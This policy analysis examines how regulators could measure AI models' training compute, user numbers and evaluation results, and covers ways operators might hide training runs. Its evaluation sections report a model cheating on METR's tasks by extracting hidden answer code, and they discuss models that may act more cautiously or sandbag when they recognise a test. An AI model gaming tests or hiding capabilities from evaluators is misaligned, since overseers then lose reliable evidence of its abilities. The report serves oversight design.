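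In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of training runs in five-minute observations when the operator did not try to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of cases. They also tested eight ways of hiding training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the detector, hiding up to 73% of the five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small experiments, training hidden this way needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

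A data centre's meter could therefore reveal an undeclared training run, if the results hold for real data centres. However, other workloads with a similar rhythm can be mistaken for training. Designation also depends on the amount of compute used, which the method does not measure.

Kimpson and colleagues studied A100 chips and found that power readings alone are consistent with a wide range of compute totals. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. A developer could run its declared work efficiently and use the saved energy for hidden work, while keeping its total energy use within what an honest run might need. Inspectors could narrow the range by re-running the declared work on their own chips, but they would also need to know the clock speed of the developer's chips, and no reliable method for observing it is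 ready for use.

Sensors on individual chips give more detail. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp in which a probe around a chip's power cables separated training from other work with 97% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' own activity counters and achieved 98.2% accuracy, but this fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest workloads once the operator disguised them.

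*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) both rely on measurements from a single Nvidia H200. Using their methods in a data centre would mean scaling them up to tens of thousands of chips, and inspectors would have to install and protect the sensors.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a network tap that records all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors could use these records to re-run the data centre's work, but they would also need a separate cluster and a way to judge whether the work was legal. The proposal does not include either.

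### Estimates by outsiders

Outsiders can estimate compute without access to the developer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, uses the same two formulas. If a developer has published the model's parameter and token counts, the calculation takes a minute. For closed models, Epoch has to infer the inputs from indirect evidence, such as reports about the developer's chips or spending.

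Errors in several inputs compound. Suppose an outsider knows only that a developer used between 15,000 and 25,000 H100 chips for 70 to 110 days, at a utilisation between 30% and 45%. The total could be anywhere from 2.7 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The model is therefore above the EU threshold, but the outsider can't tell whether it falls under the Californian law.

According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission starts to consider a model general-purpose, and another 126 that might be above it. Epoch was therefore unsure about more than a third of these models. No outside estimate seems to be available for the leading closed models of 2026. A supervisor could use outside estimates to decide which developers to question, but would need the developers' own records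 to settle a case near the threshold.

### Is compute still worth counting?

Some critics doubt that the figure is worth this effort. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model. If so, a regulator that ranked the two by compute would have placed the less capable model higher. Better training methods and distillation can both produce a stronger model from less compute.

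Others complain that the threshold catches too many models. It dates from 2023, and according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to doing so. A higher threshold would exempt some less capable models from the extra duties, but it would also exempt more of the efficient models that worry the other critics, unless the Commission designated those individually.

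The European Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect stand-in for capability but considers it the most suitable criterion for now. A developer knows the approximate figure before training begins, when there is no model to test. Experts who disagree about whether a test result is alarming can still agree that 20,000 chips ran for 90 days. A regulator can therefore use compute to decide early which developers to question. Compute would be a poor basis for a bank-style score, because a model with twice the compute does not pose twice the risk.

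## Can regulators count an AI model's users?

A model trained with little compute can still reach millions of people, so the designation criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act include two counts of registered users. The first covers business users, and a model that reaches 10,000 of them in the EU is presumed to have high impact. The second covers end-users and has no threshold.

User counts look easier to report than FLOP, because most companies already count their customers. A regulator can probably get a usable count for a chatbot that the developer runs itself. It is much less likely to be able to count the people who use the same model through other companies' products.

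### What the AI Act leaves undefined

The Act defines the "provider" of an AI system and the "deployer" that uses it professionally, but it doesn't define a registered user. In the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, making a model available on the market includes supplying it free of charge, so free accounts probably count. Someone who uses a chatbot without an account is an end-user but not a registered one, so a developer could lower its count by letting people use the chatbot without logging in.

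Many businesses connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, instead of using the developer's website. Suppose a developer has 8,000 European businesses as API customers, and one of them sells accounting software based on the model to 5,000 other businesses. The developer has 8,000 business users if only its own customers count, and 13,000 if the accounting firm's customers count too. Only the higher figure triggers the presumption, and the developer may not know that figure because the 5,000 businesses' requests all come through the accounting firm.

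| How people reach the model | What the developer can usually see | What a counting rule must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without an account | Devices and visits | Whether unregistered people count |
| Company subscription | One contract and a number of employee accounts | Whether this is one user or hundreds |
| Another firm's product | Requests from that firm | Whether the firm's customers count, and who reports them |
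| Automated agents | Requests from the account that runs them | Whether to count the agents or only their owner |
| Downloaded model weights | Some downloads | Whether a download is a user |

Activity is a poor substitute for a count of people, because one employee could leave 200 AI agents running overnight. Users of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to count, because nobody has a record of all the copies made after the first download. The number of downloads doesn't show how many people use a model, since one company might download it once and offer it to 50,000 customers, while a student might download it ten times and never use it.

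People also register for a service rather than for the model that the Annex covers. If a chatbot with 100 million accounts sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model, the developer has to decide whether to count 100 million users for each model or only those whose questions reached it.

Deciding which users count as businesses is also difficult. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large digital gatekeepers, has a similar threshold of 10,000 business users, alongside 45 million monthly end-users, according to the law firm De Bandt. It counts businesses that were active during the year, whereas the AI Act's registered users could include accounts unused for years. In June 2026 the General Court, which hears challenges to Commission decisions, annulled the designation of Meta's Marketplace under the Digital Markets Act. One reason was that the identification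 of its business users had become inadequate after changes to the platform in 2023, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. A self-employed translator who uses a chatbot through a private account would be just as hard to identify.

Scientists at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre could help develop a method for counting users. In 2025 the Commission spent €1 million on technical and scientific support from the centre's algorithmic transparency unit in enforcing the rules for online platforms, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The report's description of this work doesn't mention counting AI users, and it is unclear whether the centre has studied the question.

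### The count that online platforms already publish

The closest working example is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Since February 2023, these services have had to publish their average number of monthly active recipients in the EU at least every six months. The Commission designates services with 45 million or more, about 10% of the EU's population, as "very large". Designated services must assess the risks they create and undergo annual independent audits. Designation under the DSA applies to a service and is separate from the designation of a model under the AI Act.

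A person becomes an active recipient of a platform by posting content or seeing it. On a search engine, the person has to enter a query and see results. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) deals with several cases that the AI Act leaves open:

- People count whether or not they have an account or are logged in.
- On a marketplace, sellers and advertisers count, and so do visitors who buy nothing.
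- Someone who uses several devices should count once, if the provider can tell.
- Providers may leave out bots that they can identify.

The guidance does not bind the Commission and leaves some uncertainty. Providers are not allowed to track people just to avoid counting them twice. If a service has 40 million logged-in users and records another 15 million devices whose users aren't logged in, some of those devices belong to people it has already counted. The true number is between 40 and 55 million, a range that includes the threshold.

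The counting period is also confusing, because the law requires a monthly average but the guidance refers to everybody who used the service at least once in the previous six months. If 90 million people each use a service in two of the six months, spread evenly over the period, the monthly average is 30 million, well below the threshold of 45 million, but the six-month total is twice the threshold. The wording of the law supports the lower figure.

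Averaging over six months makes the user count hard to manipulate. A service with 46 million users a month would have to turn away 6 million for a whole month to bring its average down to 45 million. It may not get those users back, whereas a bank that cuts its derivatives in December can rebuild them afterwards.

Providers publish their user figures on their own websites and have to send them to the European Commission only on request. The Commission can also ask how the figures were calculated, and it can base a designation on other data if it hears the company first. Pornhub declared 33 million users in 2023, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission reminds online platforms and search engines of obligation*. The Commission designated it that December, and its list of designated services now gives the number as "above 45" million, which the Commission determined itself.

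Some companies avoid giving an exact number of users. Spotify declared "less than 45 million" in 2023, when a Commission spokesperson complained about estimates and insisted that "a number is a number", as Agence Europe reported. Booking.com still gives only an estimate of more than 45 million for the first half of 2026 on its *Digital Services Act* page, and warns that the methods require significant judgment.

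The Commission could settle many of these questions by adopting a counting method in a delegated act. As of February 2026, it had made this a lower priority, according to *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026).

### Zalando: 83 million or 30 million?

The online fashion shop Zalando sells its own stock and hosts other sellers through its Partner Programme. Only the Partner Programme makes it an online platform under the DSA. The Commission counted everyone who used the site, more than 83 million people a month, and designated it in April 2023. Zalando argued for a figure of about 30 million, based on the value of the partners' sales.

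Sales are a weak guide to how many people saw the partners' products. A customer might look at a partner's shoes and then buy a coat from Zalando. For some products, Zalando and its partners also shared a product page, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size.

In September 2025 the General Court ruled for the Commission, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025). The court held that the Commission could treat all of Zalando's visitors as having seen partners' content, because Zalando couldn't separate those who had from those who hadn't. Zalando said it would appeal and complained that the lack of a common method led to inconsistent decisions, according to heise online's *Classification as VLOP*.

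The ruling gives companies a reason to keep better records, because a company that can't separate its users may have to accept the larger number. An AI regulator could adopt the same rule for a chatbot that runs on several models. Unless the developer could show which accounts had used which model, the regulator would count every account as a user of every model.

The European Commission now lists two figures for Zalando, 74.5 million for retail and 26.8 million for third-party content. LinkedIn also has two, 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million logged-out visits. These can't be added, because one person can make many visits, but the logged-in users alone pass the threshold.

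### Who decides how to count?

The Commission charges very large services an annual fee to pay for their supervision. A service with more users pays a larger share, so companies have another reason to report a low number.

To set the fees for 2023, the Commission estimated the users of all services with one method, using data from Sensor Tower and Similarweb, two firms that estimate app use and web traffic. It did not rely on the companies' own counts because the companies had used different methods and data, and some had claimed confidentiality, according to the General Court of the European Union's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025). TikTok objected that the Commission should have used the reported figures and asked for more information if it doubted them.

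The judges accepted the common method. They pointed out that the fee depends on a service's number of users relative to the others, which makes comparability especially important. Banks' scores work the same way. In a simplified example, two services with 100 million users each share a cost of €40 million equally. If one of them reports only 60 million, its share falls from €20 million to:

60 ÷ (60 + 100) × 40 = €15 million

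The honest service then pays €25 million.

The Commission still lost the case, and a similar one brought by Meta, because it had put the method in an annex to each fee decision. The judges held that the method is an essential element and belongs in a delegated act, which the Commission can adopt only after consulting national experts. Because the companies did owe a fee, the court kept the decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025).

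The General Court of the European Union also held that "active recipient" must mean the same thing for fees as for designation, so a counting method adopted to divide up costs could also affect which services the Commission designates. For AI models, the Commission could define "registered user" by using its power to amend Annex XIII.

### What ChatGPT's figures measure

OpenAI publishes a DSA user count for ChatGPT search, ChatGPT's web search features. It reported 11.2 million monthly users in October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. The average was 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025, and in April 2026 OpenAI published a figure of about 159 million. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest figure as 185.6 million for the six months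 to 30 September 2026, more than four times the threshold.

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The delay had little to do with the number of users. In April the Commission was still assessing how to classify the service (Brandstätter, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*, 2026). It eventually described ChatGPT as a hybrid service that qualifies as a search engine because it answers prompts partly by searching the web (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026). OpenAI must meet the additional duties within four months of notification, by about the end of December (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026).

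The Commission lists ChatGPT as a whole, while OpenAI's count covers only search. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a poem without triggering a web search may therefore use the designated service without being counted. The Commission had not published its decision by early November, so outsiders couldn't see how it dealt with this difference. OpenAI does not explain its method alongside the figure, and it warns readers not to use the number for anything other than the DSA.

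The warning is reasonable for the AI Act, because the DSA figure includes people without accounts, leaves out ChatGPT users who don't search, and doesn't show which model people used. The figure is good evidence that OpenAI has a very large European audience, but it can't replace a count of a particular model's registered users.

Companies' announcements are even harder to interpret. OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026.

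| | DSA count | Announced weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Area | EU | World |
| Period | Average of six monthly counts | A week, often without a date |
| Who counts | Defined in law | The company decides, usually without publishing a definition |
| Updates | At least every six months | Whenever the company chooses |

The EU's share of OpenAI's users cannot be calculated by dividing 185.6 million by 1.2 billion, which gives 15%, because one figure is a weekly count and the other is monthly. A monthly count includes more occasional users. If 100 people use a service every day and another 100 use it once every four weeks, the service has 200 monthly users but only about 125 weekly users. Two services with the same number of weekly users can have very different numbers of monthly users.

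In *VLOPs or flops*, the digital rights group Access Now compared the platforms' declared user counts with their marketing figures. Such a comparison takes little work and can suggest questions for a supervisor to ask. But a large gap does not prove that a company has misreported, because the two figures may cover different people.

### How far outside records can check a count

Billing records are the best evidence for business users. An invoice usually gives the customer's name, address and tax number, so a supervisor can tell whether the business is in the EU. If a developer has invoiced 11,000 different EU businesses for access to a model, that is above the threshold of 10,000, and the supervisor doesn't need to count free accounts. If it has invoiced 7,000, the supervisor still needs to know about free accounts and customers who pay through a cloud company or another reseller. Invoices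 cover only a small part of the audience for a chatbot that most people use for free.

App stores record how many times people download an app. The number is useful for spotting an implausible report, but it is a poor measure of active use. One person may install the app on two devices, another may delete it after a day, and others may use only the website.

Traffic panels cover websites as well as apps. A measurement firm observes a sample of people or devices and uses it to estimate the total. Near a threshold, even a good sample may not be precise enough. Roblox, a gaming platform that the Commission designated on the same day as ChatGPT, declared 46.6 million users, or about 10.4% of an EU population of 450 million. With a perfectly random panel of 10,000 people, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level would be:

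1.96 × √(0.104 × 0.896 ÷ 10,000) × 450 million ≈ 2.7 million

The panel's estimate for Roblox would range from 43.9 to 49.3 million users, so it couldn't show whether the company had more than 45 million. For ChatGPT search, the margin would be about 4 million on a count of 185.6 million, so the total would clearly be above 45 million.

Panels are not perfectly random because some kinds of people are more likely to refuse to take part, and a larger sample doesn't correct this bias. The bias matters more for designation than for dividing up fees. If a panel underestimates every service's users by 20%, each service's share of the total stays the same, but Roblox's estimate drops to 37 million, which is below the threshold. Panels also can't count the people who use a model through an API, because their traffic goes to the firm whose product contains the model.

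The most detailed evidence is in the developer's server logs. A supervisor could choose a few days at random, ask for the records and repeat the count. It would still have to trust that the logs were complete, but it could compare them with invoices and panel estimates. If all three gave totals of the same order of magnitude, that would settle most cases far from a threshold. None of them would show how many people use open-weight copies or how many customers an API account serves. The accounting firm in the earlier example would have to report its 5,000 business customers itself.

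### Are user numbers secret?

Companies with the largest chatbots announce their total number of users to attract customers and investors, and the DSA already requires many of them to publish a European figure. OpenAI publishes the total EU audience for ChatGPT search on its website, so it would struggle to claim that the number is a trade secret.

Breakdowns are more sensitive because rivals could use the number of paying businesses in each country, or the volume of requests from each API customer, to decide where to compete. A developer that sells only through an API may never have published even its total number of customers. But the presumption in Annex XIII depends only on whether that total reaches 10,000, so the Commission could announce that a model has reached the threshold without revealing who the customers are or how much they buy.

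## Can evaluation results be reported like a bank indicator?

The criteria in Annex XIII include training compute, user numbers and evaluation results. Evaluation results are the closest of the three to what regulators want to know, because they measure what a model can do rather than how much computation went into training it or how widely it is used. But they also depend on the test conditions. A developer can change a result without changing the model, by allowing more attempts or better tools.

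A regulator could already ask every developer for the same details about each test. But the scores would be comparable only if the developers also ran the same test under the same conditions. The regulator would have to replace that test often, because the best models can now master a hard one within about a year.

### What a template row would contain

A bank can report a single number for each indicator because the reporting instructions specify everything else. A test score needs at least six more entries, including the harness, which is the software, tools and settings used to run the model on the test.

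| Entry | Invented example | Why the regulator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | Version 2, all 200 questions | A developer could leave out the hard questions |
| Harness | Web search allowed, 100,000 tokens per question | Better tools can raise the score |
| Number of attempts | Five per question, best answer counts | More attempts give more chances to succeed |
| Scoring rule | Model must select every correct option; cheating counts as failure | An easy rule can hide differences between models |
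| Model version | The released version, with safeguards switched off | Safeguards can make a model refuse questions it could answer |
| Date | 15 March 2027 | Developers update their models, and test questions leak |

The number of attempts alone can more than triple a result. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem each time it tries. If it gets five independent attempts and the best one counts, its chance rises to:

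1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

The scoring rule also matters, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) shows with a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. The test's designers later ran both models on a harder version, in which the model must find all the correct answers. This time o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version had probably hidden the improvement.

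*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) already provides a standard format that could hold such a row. Each record covers who ran the test, on which model, with which settings, and how to read the score. Software checks each record for missing fields, and contributors have to correct errors openly instead of overwriting the original. However, the format has few compulsory fields, because its designers wanted to include older results with missing details. The banks' workbook would not calculate a total with such gaps.

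These details can explain large differences in scores. Two reports scored the older model LLaMA 65B at 63.7 and 48.8 on the same multiple-choice test, and Batzner and colleagues attribute the gap to different harnesses.

Most published results lack this information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined 50,461 combinations of model, test and measure, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test. For the 180 pairs of model and test with results from both the developer and an outside evaluator, the outside evaluators had disclosed 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers none. Some of the missing settings may be in documents that the database didn't capture. The project's website, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, covers a different set of results and reports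 that 78% have at least one undisclosed setting.

A supervisor would also struggle to find a second figure to compare with the developer's. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-test pairs had a score from only one party. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same measure, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold.

### How METR got three answers

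A result can be open to dispute even when its row is complete. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, measures a model's "50% time horizon". This is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's tests include over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

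When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
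| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

A simplified example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take people 16 hours. It solves three without cheating, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its time horizon is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 16 hours. If the four disputed attempts are excluded, the model solves three of six and its horizon is 16 hours.

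Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about an advanced model, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

A regulator could require all developers to count cheating as failure. The scores would then follow one rule, but if two models were equally able, the one that cheated more would appear weaker. METR believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the template would have to standardize the wording too.

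### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal for itself. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published two sets of results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the day the model launched in September 2026. The table gives the scores and costs from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* for four of the six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

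| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The harnesses differ in what they keep from the model's earlier work. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes, so the model may have to redo any reasoning it didn't write down. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that these two settings tripled its scores on the test.

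Many journalists soon compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW admitted that it had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, the one used for Sol's score.

Both of Astra's scores are useful. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its own company's tools. A regulator would need the Standard score to rank models, but should look at the higher of the two scores to judge how dangerous a model could be, because users may have the same tools.

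### Faulty questions and leaked answers

Regulators also need to know whether the questions are sound. SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the best-known coding benchmarks, consists of 500 problems from real software projects. The model reads a description of each problem and changes the code, and it succeeds if the code passes hidden tests.

OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). In one case, the hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so a model could fix the problem properly and still fail. The fault rate applies only to these difficult problems, but if all 82 were impossible, the highest possible score on the whole test would be 83.6%.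 The best models had already reached 80.9%.

Some models had been trained on the answers, so they passed problems that should have been almost impossible. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact code change that the project's programmers had made. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also reproduced details of solutions. The faulty tests lower the scores of capable models and leaked answers raise the scores of models that can reproduce them, so an outsider can't tell from a score how much each affected it.

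In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of the test's 731 public tasks, after which the company withdrew its recommendation. A human-supervised automated review flagged 200 tasks as broken, and experienced software engineers flagged 249.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. Even by the lower estimate of faults, only 531 tasks were sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. This was possible because some of the hidden tests were too weak to catch an incomplete solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

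### How long a test stays useful

A sound test also stops distinguishing between models once the best ones solve nearly everything. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fourteen months later, OpenAI claimed 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*. After a correction described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the set now has 43 problems, so each is worth 2.3 points, and models scoring 98% and 100% might differ by a single answer.

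Unlike test scores, bank indicators have no ceiling, because a bank's exposures can always grow. The timetable is also a problem, because the Basel Committee's process takes about eleven months from the reporting date to the published list. In eight months, the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. An annual AI exercise could therefore publish the results of a test that no longer distinguishes between the leading models.

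### When a low score pays

Developers usually want high scores because high scores attract customers. If a high score brought extra legal duties, developers would have a reason to aim lower, just as banks have a reason to shrink their balance sheets in December.

A developer could obtain a low score without misreporting anything. Astra scored 17.5% with low reasoning effort and the Standard harness, and 99.9% under better conditions. The developer could also leave the safeguards on, so that the model refuses dangerous questions, or put little effort into finding prompts that work. A regulator could require the developer to report the highest score it has obtained with any tools it offers to customers, and then compare that score with the developer's advertising.

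A model that recognises it is being tested might also act more cautiously than it would with real users, or perform badly on purpose. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the test environment. METR warns that if future models misbehave less in tests, they may only have learned to avoid detection. It says ordinary testing before release can't rule this out, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

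Companies in other industries have manipulated safety evidence. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests as a reason for AI developers to explain their methods in detail.

### What the reporting standards ask for

McCaslin and colleagues propose STREAM, a standard for what a developer should publish about tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

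| Group | Criteria | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger that the test relates to, the scores that would show whether the model has the ability, and an example question |
| Construction and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, the origin of the answer key, and how human or automatic graders worked |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and limits used to bring out its abilities |
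| Performance | 3 | Average or maximum scores, uncertainty, number of runs and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts performed and who they were, or a reason for using another comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | Conclusions, evidence that would have changed them, forecasts, time allowed for review and any disagreements |

Each criterion has a minimum requirement worth half a point and a stricter one worth a full point. On uncertainty, for instance, a developer gets half a point for reporting a confidence interval and a full point if it also states the number of runs and labels the figures clearly. A developer can meet a criterion without publishing sensitive details by showing them to an independent body that vouches for them.

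STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting. A developer could describe a poor test perfectly and receive full marks.

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders. Each of 16 criteria was partly met by at least one report, but no report met the other seven.

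Individual tests were documented less well. For their best-documented tests, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. None of the companies published an example question, a full account of how it had prompted the model, or the specific results that would have changed its conclusions.

These reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and the researchers thought reporting was becoming more detailed. All three researchers had helped write the standard. To limit the effect of their own judgment, they had two people assess most of the tests separately and invited the companies to object.

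The standards differ in how much work they leave to developers. Under STREAM, the developer is supposed to put everything in one document, whereas Evaluation Cards gathers information automatically from existing sources and shows readers what is missing. For the median test, developers and test designers have supplied only 10.7% of the information for the card's 28 fields. Audit Cards, another proposal from 2025, records the circumstances of an evaluation, such as its resources and any independent review. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the safety tests of eight developers, including whether they tested the model version they released.

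Like the Code of Practice, these standards let developers choose which test to run. Some companies already voluntarily report results on a common test. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published ARC-AGI scores in their model reports in 2025, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

### Who should run the test?

A public institute could give every model the same test with the same harness. Its results would be easier to compare than scores from several companies, and it would have no reason to aim for a low score. It would still need each developer's help to bring out a model's full abilities. Without OpenAI's adapter, for example, a tester would have measured Astra at no more than 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3. The UK AI Security Institute already tests models with the developers' cooperation.

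The terms of access can also limit a tester's independence. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's full reasoning and a guide to its harness, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's public account. METR says this requirement didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. A public institute with legal powers, such as those the European Commission has under Article 92, would not have to accept these terms.

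Cost is a smaller obstacle for some tests. ARC Prize ran Astra on its semi-private games twelve times, across six levels of effort and two harnesses, at a total cost of about $359,000. Writing and checking new questions every year would probably cost more.

If the regulator kept the questions secret, developers couldn't train their models on the answers, but outsiders would be unable to check the questions for faults. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-bench because it could read the tasks and their hidden tests. A regulator with a secret test would therefore need independent experts to check every question. It could publish one example to show readers what the test involves without giving much away.

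Secret questions can also leak through the developer's servers, even if the regulator has logging switched off. The regulator would therefore have to replace questions regularly, and a model's score could change because the test had become easier or harder. Keeping some old questions for a few years would help the regulator compare results over time, although some developers might have seen those questions by then.

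### Publishing only the verdict

A regulator could also keep the score confidential and announce only whether a model had crossed a threshold. This would reveal less to competitors, and small errors would matter only near the threshold, as with training compute. But readers couldn't recalculate the result the way they can with a bank's score, and developers would have a strong reason to keep their models' scores just below the threshold.

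It helps if the regulator sets the threshold before the test. In one example invented by McCaslin and colleagues, novices score 60% on a fairly easy multiple-choice test. A model that scores lower probably lacks expert laboratory skills, but a higher score only means it needs further testing. This kind of test can still rule out a danger in weaker models after the strongest ones have mastered it.

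Experts can sometimes reach a verdict without agreeing on a number. Despite its three estimates, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It used judgment to reach this verdict, drawing on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had supplied.

A fixed threshold would have given no clear answer. If the limit had been a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below it if cheating counted as failure and above it if cheating counted as success. Discarding those attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, but the confidence interval extended far above the limit. The regulator would therefore need a third verdict, "inconclusive", and a rule on which duties apply until someone runs a better test.

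## What can be published without giving away trade secrets?

Announcing only whether a model crossed a threshold reveals little, but a regulator can usually publish more, such as a rough figure, which helps rivals far less than an exact one. Trade-secret law doesn't stop lawmakers from requiring publication, but it limits what officials may release without such a requirement. In the United States, it can also entitle the company to compensation.

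### What counts as a trade secret

Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, information is a trade secret if it meets three conditions. It must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it and can't easily get it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And whoever controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The main American statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, has a very similar test. The owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have actual or potential economic value because it is secret.

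The exact training compute of a closed model probably passes both tests. A user total announced to investors and a test score from a launch announcement do not, because a company can't make a published figure secret again. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, note that the developer AI21 Labs disclosed training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. AI21 can withhold the figures for newer models, but its rivals still have the one from 2024.

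A combination of known facts can also be secret. For example, everyone may know that a developer trains on web pages, books and code, but only the developer knows the proportions.

Information that qualifies as a trade secret can still be made public in some cases. The directive does not override laws that require companies to disclose trade secrets in the public interest, or laws that allow authorities to release what companies have submitted.

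### Commercial value, security and hazardous content

Companies and officials have three reasons for withholding information. A regulator needs to know which one applies, because a measure that addresses one may not address the others.

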